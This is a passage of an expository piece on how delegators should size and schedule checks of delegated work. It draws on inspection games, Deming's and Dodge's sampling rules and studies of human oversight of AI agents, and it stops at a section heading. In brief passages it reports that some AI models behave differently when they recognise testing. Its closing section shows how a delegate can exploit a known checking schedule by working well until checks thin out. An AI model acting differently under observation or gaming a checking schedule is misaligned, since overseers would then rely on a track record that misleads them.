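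They impose this restriction because a delegator who could pay only when she inspects would need very few inspections. In the inspection game above, she could inspect one job in a hundred and pay the delegate 1,000 points if she found that he had worked, and nothing for the other 99 jobs. His average pay would just cover his effort, and she would spend less than a tenth of a point per job on inspections. This scheme replaces the enormous penalty with an enormous reward, but few people would work for such a small chance of being paid.

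In their main example, with payoffs multiplied here by 100, the delegator gains 100 points if the task succeeds. If the delegate makes no effort, the task still succeeds 10% of the time. A modest effort takes 10 points from his payoff and raises the chance of success to 50%, while a careful effort takes 35 points and guarantees success. The delegator loses 10 points if she checks whether he made the careful effort.

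| Policy | Payment for success | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 50 | 50 |
| Always inspect | 35 | 55 |
| Inspect one time in three | 37.5 | 59.2 |

Without inspections, the delegator has to pay the delegate 15 points more than his effort is worth, because otherwise he would do better by making a modest effort and taking an even chance of being paid. If she always inspects, she has to pay only for his effort, but she spends 10 points on checking. With random inspections, she saves most of the extra pay and spends a third as much on checking.

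The last row differs from the figures that Ezra and colleagues give, which are a payment of 35, inspections three times in seven and a gain of about 60.7. With those figures, the payment only just covers the delegate's careful effort, so he gains nothing from it. He would instead do nothing, which is worth 2 points to him because he has a 10% chance of success and a four in seven chance of avoiding inspection. The policy in the table makes all three actions worth 2.5 points to him, so he has no reason to depart from the careful one. The correction is small, and random inspection is still the best of the three policies.

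Inspecting the delegate is worthwhile in this example even though he is indifferent to risk. Limited liability explains this apparent contradiction with Harris and Raviv, because the delegate can't put up 65 points in advance. If he could pay the delegator that amount and keep the 100 for success, he would make the careful effort without any inspection, and she would be better off than under any policy in the table.

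The best inspection policy can be hard to find when the delegate has many possible actions. Ezra and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the best fixed set of inspections as long as inspecting more never costs less. Choosing inspections at random can be better than any fixed set by a factor that may grow in proportion to the number of actions, but a quick method for finding the best random policy exists only for some kinds of inspection cost.

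An efficient method for choosing what to inspect exists if each addition to an inspection costs no more when the inspection already covers more. Monitoring software that tracks several things at once plausibly meets this condition. For a somewhat wider class of costs, the number of prices that any method has to look up can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

### When watching makes the delegate work less

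In all these models, the delegate works only because of what he stands to gain or lose. But many people do more than they have to, and may stop doing so if the delegator seems to distrust them. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this in an experiment with pairs of players.

One player, the agent, started with 120 points and chose how many to give up. The other player, the principal, started with nothing and received two points for each one the agent gave up. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment. Agents stated in advance what they would give in each case. A purely selfish agent would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if one was imposed, so imposing a minimum ought to help the principal.

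| Minimum available to the principal | Average given when left free | Average given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Imposing a minimum of 5 cut the average contribution by half. A minimum of 20 did little harm, because the substantial amount it forced selfish agents to give made up for most of what the others withheld. Most of the agents who reacted badly told Falk and Kosfeld that they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a restriction of their freedom. Agents also gave more under a minimum of 10 when the experimenters imposed it than when the principal chose it.

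The experiment is only indirect evidence about monitoring. The principal gathered no information and couldn't catch anyone, since the agent's contribution was never hidden. The experiment shows that a restriction can offend people, but an inspection might offend them more or less than a required minimum does.

The size of the effect is also in doubt. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 three times. Their results largely conflicted with the original ones. The hidden costs were mostly small and usually didn't cancel the benefit of the minimum. A delegator therefore shouldn't expect watching to halve anyone's effort, although some people clearly react badly to it.

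How delegates react to control may depend on the reason for it. Schnedler and Vadovic (2011), in *Legitimacy of Control*, proposed that people find a minimum requirement more legitimate if it isn't aimed at one person, or if it protects something the principal already owns. Their experiments found lower hidden costs of control in both cases. This suggests that the analyst may cause less offence by randomly checking a quarter of all briefs, whoever wrote them, than by singling out one delegate for the same number of checks.

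### The monitoring rule with two success rates

The rule for monitoring needs a separate success rate for each case. Let p_u be the delegate's chance of success when he knows that nobody will check, and p_w his chance when he knows that someone will. Monitoring is worth its price when

(p_w − p_u)V + (1 − p_w)d(rV − k) > m.

The added term, (p_w − p_u)V, is the value of the change in the delegate's own work. It is positive if checks deter shirking and negative if they discourage the delegate. The other term on the left is the value of correcting the failures that remain. If the two success rates are equal, the added term is zero and the rule is the same as before.

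With the analyst's numbers (V = 100, m = 8 and a gain of 64 points per failure from checking), delegating with monitoring is better than delegating without it when p_w is greater than (100p_u − 56)/36.

| Success rate unwatched (p_u) | Success rate needed when watched (p_w) |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.92 | 1.00 |

If a delegate succeeds 80% of the time when unwatched, his success rate would have to fall by about a sixth under observation before the check stopped being worthwhile, because the analyst corrects most of the added failures. A drop as large as the 24% that Falk and Kosfeld found with a minimum of 10 would be enough, but the small drops in the repetitions probably would not be.

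If a delegate succeeds 90% of the time when unwatched, checking his work is already not quite worthwhile. Any discouragement from being watched makes it less so, and he would have to improve to about 94% to justify the check. If he succeeds more than 92% of the time unwatched, the analyst shouldn't check even if it would make him perfect.

If the delegator can't correct the work, only the added term is left, and monitoring is worthwhile when (p_w − p_u)V exceeds m. For the analyst, a check would then have to raise the delegate's success rate by more than eight percentage points. How she presents the check may matter as much as the size of m, because a check may lower the success rate of a delegate who takes it as an insult and raise that of one who takes it as routine.

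A delegator needs to estimate both rates for an AI system too, because some recent AI models can recognise when someone is testing them and then behave differently. In 2002, Falcone and Castelfranchi expected that artificial agents would not raise this doubt about the effect of being watched.

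## How much checking does a given level of trust call for?

A delegator can use the monitoring condition to decide whether a check is worthwhile, but not to decide how many tasks to check or how much effort to spend checking each one. As trust grows, the best amount of checking may drop from full checking to none at a certain level of trust, or it may decline gradually. It may even rise if the delegator uses checks to measure work that she wants to reward.

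### All or nothing

In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for factories that buy parts from suppliers. The factory should inspect every part if

share of parts that are defective > cost of inspecting a part ÷ cost of a missed defect,

and otherwise it should inspect none. A missed defect costs whatever it takes to dismantle, repair and retest the finished product.

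SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells two of Deming's examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test an integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set that contained a bad one, so it should have tested the circuits only if more than 1% were defective. Only 0.015% were, but the company tested every one, wasting almost $0.30 per circuit, or nearly $18 on a television with 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking was worthwhile if more than one transaction in 2,000 was wrong. One in 1,000 was wrong, so the store should have checked them all.

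Deming's rule is the monitoring condition in different notation. The share of defective parts is 1 − p, the cost of inspection is m, and the repair cost that an inspection avoids replaces d(rV − k). For the analyst, the break-even share of faulty briefs is 8/64, or 12.5%, which matches the earlier threshold of p = 0.875.

Checking only some of the work is never best under these assumptions, because every check has the same expected net effect. If the delegate's p is 0.8, each check gains the analyst 4.8 points on average, so checking half of his briefs gains her half as much as checking all of them. If p is 0.9, each check loses her 1.6 points on average, and she does best by checking none.

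The rule applies to one kind of part at a time and requires a supply of replacements. It also requires the factory to test every finished product before shipping it, and the product must fail that test if and only if the part is defective. Delegated work often has no such final test. A wrong figure in a brief goes straight to the client, so the loss from a missed defect is the harm it does there, which may be much greater than the cost of a repair.

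Deming also assumed that the supplier's process was in statistical control, meaning that the share of defects stays steady apart from chance. In that case, the factory learns nothing new about the rest of a shipment by inspecting a sample of it. This is why Deming rejected acceptance sampling, in which a factory inspects a few items to decide whether to accept the whole shipment. Baudin (2017) recounts that Deming called it a waste of money that guaranteed some customers would get defective products.

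Sampling is useful when quality is erratic. Suppose the analyst gets briefs in batches of 20. The delegate rushes half of the batches and gets 65% of those briefs right, but gets 95% right in the other half. His average is still 80%, so checking everything still gains her 4.8 points per brief. But each check gains 14.4 points in a rushed batch and loses 4.8 in a careful one. If she checks eight briefs from each batch, and checks the other twelve only if she finds an error, her average gain rises to about 5.5 points per brief.

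According to SPC for Excel, even when Deming's rule calls for no inspection, a factory must check enough parts to know that the process is still in control.

### A gradual decline

A person checking a brief can glance at the totals, compare every figure with the filings or rebuild the calculations, whereas Deming's inspector either tests a part or doesn't. Each extra minute spent checking the brief tends to reveal less than the one before.

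Suppose that checking effort s reveals a failure with probability 1 − e^(−as), where a measures how good the checker is at finding failures. Lijo's model of checking uses this curve. Hong (2023), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, writes that it is also among the most common curves in search theory, which the US Navy developed to find submarines in the Second World War.

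If a unit of effort costs c and catching a failure is worth W, the delegator's net gain from checking is

(1 − p)W(1 − e^(−as)) − cs.

She should keep checking until the next bit of effort gains exactly what it costs, which happens when a(1 − p)We^(−as) = c. Solving for s gives

s* = (1/a) ln(a(1 − p)W/c),

or zero if this is negative.

Catching a failure is worth W = rV − k = 80 points to the analyst. If a is 3 and c is 10, the expression inside the logarithm is 24(1 − p), so she should put in an effort of 0.83 if p is 0.5, 0.29 if p is 0.9, and none if p is above about 0.96.

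| Failure rate (1 − p) | Best effort | Failures detected | Tasks with an undetected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 92% | 4.2% |
| 25% | 0.60 | 83% | 4.2% |
| 12.5% | 0.37 | 67% | 4.2% |
| 6.25% | 0.14 | 33% | 4.2% |
| 3.125% | 0 | 0% | 3.1% |

Each time the delegate's failure rate halves, the best level of checking effort falls by (ln 2)/3, or about 0.23. An improvement from 50% failures to 25% therefore reduces the analyst's checking by as much as an improvement from 12.5% to 6.25%, although the first improvement prevents four times as many failures.

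The last column stays at 4.2% because the analyst always stops checking once too few failures remain hidden to justify more effort. She therefore ends up with about the same share of hidden failures from a poor delegate as from a good one, but spends more time checking the poor delegate's work.

This regularity depends on the exponential curve. In their numerical example, Huang and colleagues use a curve that flattens out more slowly, where effort s reveals a failure with probability 1 − 1/(1 + as). With the same numbers, the best effort is 0.82 at p = 0.5 and 0.18 at p = 0.9, and it reaches zero at the same level of trust as before. But the share of tasks with an undetected failure is 14% at p = 0.5 and 6% at p = 0.9. The gradual decline in effort as trust rises is therefore more robust than the exact formula.

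The right amount of checking can rise and then fall as the checker becomes more skilled. If p is 0.9 and the analyst's skill, a, is only 1, she shouldn't check at all, because she would find too little. At a = 3 she should put in an effort of 0.29. At a = 10 she should put in only 0.21, which is enough to catch 88% of failures but could be mistaken for carelessness.

In many real checks, effort declines gradually and then jumps to zero, because the checker has to do some work before she can find anything. Suppose the analyst must spend 4 points finding and opening the filings. Her optimal effort then declines gradually to about 0.41 as p rises to 0.857, where it drops to zero. Beyond that point, she would find too little to justify spending the 4 points.

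### When checking follows incentives

So far the purpose of checking has been to catch failures. A delegator may also check in order to measure work that she wants to reward, and the best amount then depends on how strongly she rewards it. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1992) describe the delegate's pay, w, with a linear contract:

w = w₀ + b(e + x + gy).

The delegate receives a base salary, w₀, and a bonus that depends on his effort, e. The delegator can't see e directly, and her measure of it includes luck, x, which she can't see either. She can see some outside influences, y, such as a company publishing its filing late, and gives them a weight, g. The strength of the incentive, b, is how much he earns for each extra unit of measured performance.

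A risk-averse delegate wants extra pay for bearing the luck in x, and this extra pay rises with the square of b, the strength of his incentives. Better monitoring makes x less noisy, which reduces the extra pay, and the reduction is larger when b is larger. A delegator should therefore spend more on monitoring when she uses stronger incentives, which Milgrom and Roberts call the monitoring intensity principle.

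Suppose the delegate wants 0.1 × b² × v points of extra pay, where b is the strength of his incentive and v is the variance of the luck, and the analyst must spend 40/v points on monitoring to bring the variance down to v. The sum of extra pay and monitoring is smallest when v is 20/b, so she should spend 1 point on monitoring if b is 0.5 and 2 points if b is 1. If she doubled b from 0.5 to 1 without monitoring more, his extra pay would rise from 1 point to 4. Spending another point on monitoring would reduce his extra pay to 2.

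The calculation doesn't contain p, but trust can still affect monitoring through b, and greater trust in a delegate's ability sometimes calls for closer monitoring. Milgrom and Roberts recommend stronger incentives for a delegate who responds more to them. Suppose one delegate produces 10b points' worth of work when paid b per point, and a more capable one produces 40b. With the same costs of risk and monitoring, the best b is 0.6 for the first and 0.9 for the second, and the analyst should spend 1.2 points on monitoring the first and 1.8 on the second.

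Trust in a delegate's willingness has the opposite effect. If he would work just as hard on a fixed salary, b can be zero, and the delegator has no bonus to calculate. So she needs to know whether she trusts his ability or his willingness. Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory distinguishes the two, which can't be told apart from a single p.

Incentives also affect what she needs to check. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multi Task Principal Agent Analyses*, point out that if volume is easy to measure and quality is not, paying by volume may lead people to produce more at the expense of quality. An analyst who starts paying by the brief should therefore check the figures more closely, even though the delegate's skill hasn't changed. Li and Yang (2016) find that the best monitoring for each task depends on how inclined the agent is to shirk it.

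In the inspection game, the checking rate doesn't depend on trust, so a delegator who wants to deter shirking can't use the logarithmic rule to decide how often to inspect.

### When stakes outweigh trust

In the logarithmic rule, the failure rate (1 − p) and the value of a caught failure (W) appear only as a product, so a delegate who fails a tenth as often needs as much checking if each caught failure is worth ten times as much. The table gives the analyst's optimal effort at different stakes, with the other numbers unchanged.

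| Stakes (V) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 1.09 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 2.40 | 1.87 | 1.10 |

A delegate who succeeds 99% of the time on a task with stakes of 10,000 needs more checking than one who succeeds half the time on an ordinary task. In surgery, for example, a second person counts the instruments however good the surgeon is.

Guidance for AI agents combines trust and stakes in a similar way. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities for AI safety by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents recommends that people approve an agent's actions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. Developers may relax these requirements as an agent proves reliable.

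This advice is much closer to the logarithmic rule than to Deming's, because checking declines gradually with trust and depends on what the action puts at risk. The logarithmic rule also gives a reason to relax checks slowly, since each halving of the failure rate justifies the same reduction in checking but takes about twice as much evidence to establish. By Lijo's formula, 59 clean tasks in a row show at 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 5% of the time, and 119 show that it fails less than 2.5% of the time. The advice also depends on the agent staying as reliable once checks are relaxed, which may not happen if it behaves differently when watched.

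*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes three depths of review for research by AI agents. Software would check consistency, format and basic statistics. People would inspect random samples and anything the software flags, and would fully review high-stakes claims. Agents would get lighter oversight in fields where people have verified them extensively, and heavier oversight in new uses. If trust and stakes multiply as they do in the logarithmic rule, an agent with a good record should qualify for lighter review on routine results well before it does on high-stakes claims.

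### Dividing a limited amount of checking

A delegator with several delegates may not have time to check each one as thoroughly as the rule recommends. AI agents make this more common because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, people don't get more time for review when a fleet of agents produces more code. In an example from *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a system called ScientistTwo generated 86 papers from 107 problems, and human reviewers read only 33 of the papers.

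A delegator with a fixed amount of checking time should divide it so that one more minute would gain the same amount for every delegate she checks. She should not check delegates whose work would gain less than that even from the first minute.

Suppose the analyst receives one brief from each of three delegates, who succeed 50%, 80% and 95% of the time. With unlimited time, she would put 0.83, 0.52 and 0.06 units of effort into checking them, a total of 1.41. If she has only 1 unit, three different ways of dividing it among the briefs give these results.

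| Division of effort | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 | Total gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 37.9 |
| Everything on the least reliable | 1 | 0 | 0 | 38.0 |
| Best division | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 44.7 |

The best way for the analyst to divide her time among the three briefs depends on how much she has. If she has less than about 0.31 units, she should spend it all on the first brief. She should split any additional time equally between the first two, and look at the third only if she has more than about 1.23 units. Checking all three equally wastes effort on the third, which is nearly always right. Concentrating on the worst delegate also wastes effort, because by the end she has already found most of his errors.

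Hong gives the same solution for a search in two places. The searcher looks only in the more likely place until it is no longer more likely than the other, then divides any further effort equally. Hong's main result is a warning that this kind of plan maximises only the searcher's estimate of the chance of detection, which may differ from the true chance, and that for any belief the searcher starts from, some other belief would have led to a better search. The analyst may have overestimated the third delegate, and she won't find out because the plan leaves him completely unchecked. Setting aside a little time for random checks of his work protects her from this mistake.

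A different rule applies when the aim is to measure something accurately and not to catch individual failures. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, consider a firm that uses AI to predict how people would answer many survey questions, and pays for some human answers to correct the predictions. The best number of human answers for each question is proportional to

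√(importance × difficulty ÷ cost of an answer).

The number of human answers a question needs grows with the square root of its difficulty. Difficulty here means the variation in people's answers that the AI's predictions don't explain. A question four times as difficult needs only twice as many answers, because each additional answer improves the average by less than the one before. In a survey of more than 2,000 people, difficulty varied tenfold across 68 questions, so the hardest question needed about three times as many answers as the easiest.

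The firm doesn't know in advance how difficult each question is, so Ye and colleagues developed a method that estimates difficulty as the answers come in. On artificial data, it matched the accuracy of an equal division while using up to 22.7% fewer human answers. On the real survey the saving was at most 4.5%, which many firms might not think worth the trouble. The benefit was larger when questions also differed in importance and cost. When all three varied together, the method reduced the error by up to 40%.

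### Trust in a delegate and confidence in one case

Trust, p, is estimated for a delegate and a kind of task, but the delegate may also know which of its answers are less reliable. A painter who is right about colours 90% of the time may be certain about white and unsure about sage green, and an AI system can attach a probability to each answer. The checker can use this confidence to choose which tasks to check when p is the same for all of them.

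The computer scientist C. K. Chow published a rule for this in 1970. A system has to answer a yes-or-no question or pass it back. A wrong answer costs 1, and passing the question back costs c. If the system thinks the probability of "yes" is x, answering "yes" has an expected cost of 1 − x. It should therefore

- answer "yes" if x is above 1 − c,
- answer "no" if x is below c, and
- pass the question back if x is in between.

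With c = 0.2, the system answers only when it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to show that the system doesn't need an exact probability, since it answers whether x is 0.88 or 0.96. The cost c can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). Lowering c reduces errors only by making the system pass back more questions, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) illustrates. Research on learning to defer, in which a system learns when to hand a case to an expert, still refers to Chow's rule. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) derives a rule that looks new and proves that it is equivalent to Chow's.

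Suppose the analyst already has the delegate's draft, which is right with probability x. Sending it unchecked is worth 100x points, checking it with her standard 8-point check is worth 56 + 36x, and writing a new brief is worth 65. She should send the draft if x is above 0.875, check it if x is between 0.25 and 0.875, and write a new brief if x is below 0.25. The lower threshold was 0.39 when she was deciding whether to delegate. It has fallen because she has already spent the 5 points on handing the task over.

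Using a delegate's confidence to choose which briefs to check can gain more than any adjustment based on p. Suppose a delegate with p = 0.8 is 98% sure of half his briefs and 62% sure of the other half, and that his confidence is accurate. Checking every brief gains the analyst 4.8 points per brief. Checking only the half he is less sure of gains 16.3 points on each, or 8.2 per brief overall, with half the checking.

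She still needs to decide how far to trust the confidence he reports. If he were right about only 85% of the briefs he called 98% certain, she should check those too. Confidence is well calibrated if about 80% of the cases a delegate calls 80% certain turn out right. A delegate may be accurate but badly calibrated, or the reverse, so she needs a separate record of each. The calibration record has to include cases the delegate was sure of, which she would otherwise skip.

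### Which cases to automate and which to give to people

Chow's rule treats the loss from passing a case back as known. In practice, that loss depends on how well people handle the cases they receive, and they may do worse than the AI system on some and better on others. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured this in a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026).

In one study, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements as true or false. For each statement, they saw a calibrated estimate from the AI model GPT-4o of the probability that it was true. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been no better than tossing a coin. But when the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was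 50%. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and have people decide the rest.

Agarwal and colleagues then tested five policies on a new group of people. The table also includes the accuracy of the AI alone.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People, with the estimate reduced to one of three levels | 72.5% |
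| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Compared with having people decide everything with the AI's help, the last policy raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and cut the time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Choosing the right cases for people mattered much more than showing them the AI's estimate, which made no clear difference on the cases they received. So having people check every answer can take more time and, if they overrule good answers too often, produce worse results. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of this to people's overconfidence in what they had found out themselves.

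The division of work changes as AI systems improve. Using people's measured accuracy at each level of AI confidence, Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access, replaced GPT-4o. The newer model was right about 86.4% of statements, and the share that people should decide fell from 45.5% to 13.9%. The gain from dividing the statements between people and the AI, compared with letting the AI decide them all, fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4.

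These policies maximise accuracy and ignore the time people spend checking. With GPT-4o, giving a statement to a person raised the chance of a correct answer by about 5 percentage points (2.3/0.455). With GPT-5.6 Sol, the increase is about 3 points. A person took about 44 seconds on each of these statements. A delegator who counts that time should therefore ask for a human decision only if getting the answer right is worth more than about 15 minutes of a person's time with the older model, or about 25 minutes with the newer one. The best amount of human checking may already be zero for a trivial claim, but 44 seconds is still well worth spending on a claim that could ruin someone's reputation.

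## When should checks happen, and how should a track record change them?

Suppose the analyst asks an AI agent to build a financial model in a hundred steps, each relying on the ones before it. If step 12 goes wrong and she checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 89 steps. If she checks after every step, she loses almost no work but spends her whole day checking.

### How often to check a long task

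Let c be the cost of a check, e the chance that a step goes wrong, and w the loss from each step that the agent has to redo. If the analyst checks every n steps, the checks cost c/n per step. An error is about equally likely anywhere between two checks, so on average it spoils n/2 steps before she finds it. The total cost per step is

c/n + ewn/2.

Checking less often saves on checks but wastes more steps. The total is smallest when the two costs are equal, which happens at

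n = √(2c/(ew)).

If a check costs 10 points, a wasted step costs 20 and 1% of steps go wrong, the delegator should check every 10 steps. Checks and wasted work then cost an average of 1 point each per step. If the error rate falls to 0.25%, she should check every 20 steps. The frequency of checks falls with the square root of the error rate, so a delegate who errs a hundredth as often still needs a tenth as many checks.

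The analyst doesn't need to know the error rate precisely. If she thinks it is 4% when it is really 1%, she checks every 5 steps instead of every 10, and her cost per step rises only from 2 points to 2.5.

Only the fixed part of a check belongs in c, such as the time she needs to stop her own work and remember what the agent was doing. If she also has to read a line of the log for every step, that reading doesn't belong in c, because she reads the same number of lines however she spaces the checks. If a check had no fixed part, she should check after every step.

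The formula is an approximation that assumes errors are rare within each interval. Suppose a check uses 1,000 points and 5% of steps go wrong. The formula gives an interval of 45 steps, but 90% of such intervals would contain an error, and the best interval by exact calculation is about 32 steps. If the formula gives more steps than the task has, one check at the end is usually enough. If it gives less than one step, the analyst should consider doing the task herself.

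The formula also counts every wasted step as an equal loss. If step 60 sends the model to a client, she should check just before that step, whatever the interval, because she can't take the model back afterward.

### A schedule for uneven steps

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a schedule for checking tasks in which some steps fail more often than others. They first watched eight people supervise commercial AI agents on jobs such as booking a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most followed the same cycle of checking whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, going through the agent's history from the beginning to find the first wrong step. They then told the agent how to correct that step and waited while it redid everything from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, which most commercial agents required.

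The schedule minimises the expected time that this cycle takes. For any point up to which the user knows the work is right, and any choice of next check, the expected time left is the sum of

- the time to confirm the result at the next check,
- the chance that everything up to that check is right, times the expected time left from there, and
- for each step that might be the first wrong one, the chance that it is, times the sum of the diagnosis time, the redo time and the expected time left from the step before it.

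A computer can solve this with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the task and records the best next check at each point. A small case can be solved by hand. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the agent takes five steps, which succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Suppose confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one minute. The calculation leaves out the time taken by the agent's first run and the user's corrections because those times don't affect the schedule.

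If only step 5 remains, the expected time t satisfies t = 1 + 0.15(1 + 1 + t), so t is 1.53 minutes. If steps 4 and 5 remain, the user could check after each, which takes 3.06 minutes on average. Or she could wait until both are done. The first wrong step is then step 4 with probability 0.15 and step 5 with probability 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, so the expected time u satisfies

u = 1 + 0.15(1 + 2 + u) + 0.1275(2 + 1 + 1.53),

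which gives 2.39 minutes. She should therefore skip the check after step 4. Repeating the calculation for the earlier steps gives the whole schedule.

| Steps known to be right | Best next check | Expected minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| 0 | After step 2 | 7.51 |

She should check after step 2 and again after step 5. If the first check shows that step 2 was wrong, the agent redoes it and she checks again after step 3. Leaving the first check until the end would take at least 9.49 minutes, because the two least reliable steps come first and an early error spoils the most work.

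#### Does it save people time?

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people who supervised simulated agents shopping online, editing images and playing a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. They shortened the task by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late.

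The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because intermediate checks only add time to a run without errors. Only one of each participant's seven trials was free of errors, but about a third of runs would be at the error rates the schedules assumed.

Where the checks fall also seems to matter less than how many there are. In simulations of the same three tasks, checking at random steps took only slightly longer than following the computed schedule, as long as the average number of checks was right. All steps within each of these tasks were equally reliable, so a delegator with a task like that could use the square-root rule and do nearly as well. The full calculation should be more useful when reliability varies. In a simulated 16-step task with four error-prone steps in the middle, the calculation concentrated the checks on those steps.

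The study assumed that agents got 87.5% to 93% of steps right, in line with benchmarks on which they completed only about 30% of multi-step tasks. Agents have since become much more accurate, so a given task needs fewer checks. In another simulation of a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, but only one check at the end when it got 99% right.

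The square-root rule gives similar results. In that task, a check takes 10 seconds and each wasted step takes about 13, so the interval between checks is 4 steps at 91% accuracy and 12 at 99%. But people also give more accurate agents longer tasks. At 99.99% accuracy, the interval is about 124 steps, so a 1,000-step task still needs about eight checks.

### Checking less after a good run

A participant in Zhou and colleagues' study compared the agent to a new employee. She would want to see the intermediate steps until the employee had done the job correctly several times. After that, she would want to see only the finished work. Factories have had explicit rules of this kind since 1943, when Harold Dodge, a statistician at Bell Laboratories, published a plan for goods that come off a production line one at a time.

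Under Dodge's continuous sampling plan, an inspector checks every item until a set number in a row, i, are good. He then checks only a random fraction f of the items. As soon as he finds a bad one, he goes back to checking everything. If a share e of the items are bad, the share he checks in the long run is

f/(f + (1 − f)(1 − e)^i).

Suppose the analyst checks every brief until ten in a row are right, and then checks one in five at random. For the table, we assume that she finds and corrects every error in the briefs she checks.

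| Delegate's error rate | Briefs she checks | Faulty briefs that reach the client |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 29% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 42% | 5.8% |
| 15% | 56% | 6.6% |
| 20% | 70% | 6.0% |
| 40% | 98% | 0.9% |

Under Dodge's plan, as long as the delegate's error rate stays steady, no more than about 6.6% of the briefs that reach the client are faulty in the long run, even if the delegator doesn't know the rate. Deming's all-or-nothing rule would be better if she did know it, but Dodge's plan is for a delegator who doesn't or who fears that the rate will change. The plan takes time to react to a change, so if the delegate gets worse while the delegator is checking one brief in five, an average of four faulty briefs reach the client before she catches one.

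The US military's sampling standard, MIL-STD-105, applied the same idea to whole shipments, or lots. The inspector checked a sample from each lot, then accepted or rejected the whole lot. In the 1963 version, these rules determined how strict the next inspection would be.

| Current inspection | What happens | Next inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two of five consecutive lots fail | Tightened |
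| Tightened | Five lots in a row pass | Normal |
| Tightened | Ten lots in a row stay on tightened inspection | None until the supplier improves |
| Normal | Ten lots in a row pass with few defects, and production is steady | Reduced |
| Reduced | One lot fails, or production becomes irregular | Normal |

A supplier needs ten good lots to earn reduced inspection and loses it after one bad lot. This fits the beta distribution, in which one failure lowers a good delegate's estimated success rate much more than one success raises it. Normal inspection also resumes when production changes, and this rule is just as sensible for AI agents. Checking should return to normal when a provider updates the model, even if nothing has failed yet.

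People may relax much sooner than Dodge's inspector, who would wait for a whole run of correct results. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents that write code, reports that participants caught more hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but that this advantage shrank if a correct result came in between. One correct result is very weak evidence that the agent has improved.

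AI agents also adjust how much they check a partner to its track record. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), the more capable models checked a partner with a good record 60–85% less than they did with no memory of that record. Their trust returned slowly after a failure, and failures close together did more lasting damage to it than the same number spread out.

Dodge's plan has nearly the opposite effect. Three failures in quick succession prolong one period of full checking, while three failures far apart cause three separate periods. The military standard is closer to the AI agents' behaviour, because two failures in five lots lead to tightened inspection and two in fifty may not. Reacting strongly to a cluster makes sense if the cluster is a sign that something has changed. If the failures fall together by chance, the delegator should count them the same as any others.

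### How a delegate can exploit the rules

Dodge designed his plan for machines, whose output doesn't depend on how often it is inspected. But a delegate who knows the rule can work well until the checks become rare and then let the quality drop.

In the earlier inspection game, the delegate works only if the delegator inspects at least a quarter of the jobs. If she uses Dodge's plan with the analyst's numbers, he works on ten jobs to get through the full checking, then shirks until she catches him, which takes five jobs on average. He averages 30.7 points per job, slightly more than the 30 he would get by always working. She loses 3.2 points per job, even though she inspects 11 of every 15 jobs.

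She could prevent this by inspecting 26% of jobs after the good run instead of 20%. A good record can therefore justify fewer checks, but she still needs to inspect at least a quarter of this delegate's jobs unless he has something else to lose.

#### Evidence from nursing homes

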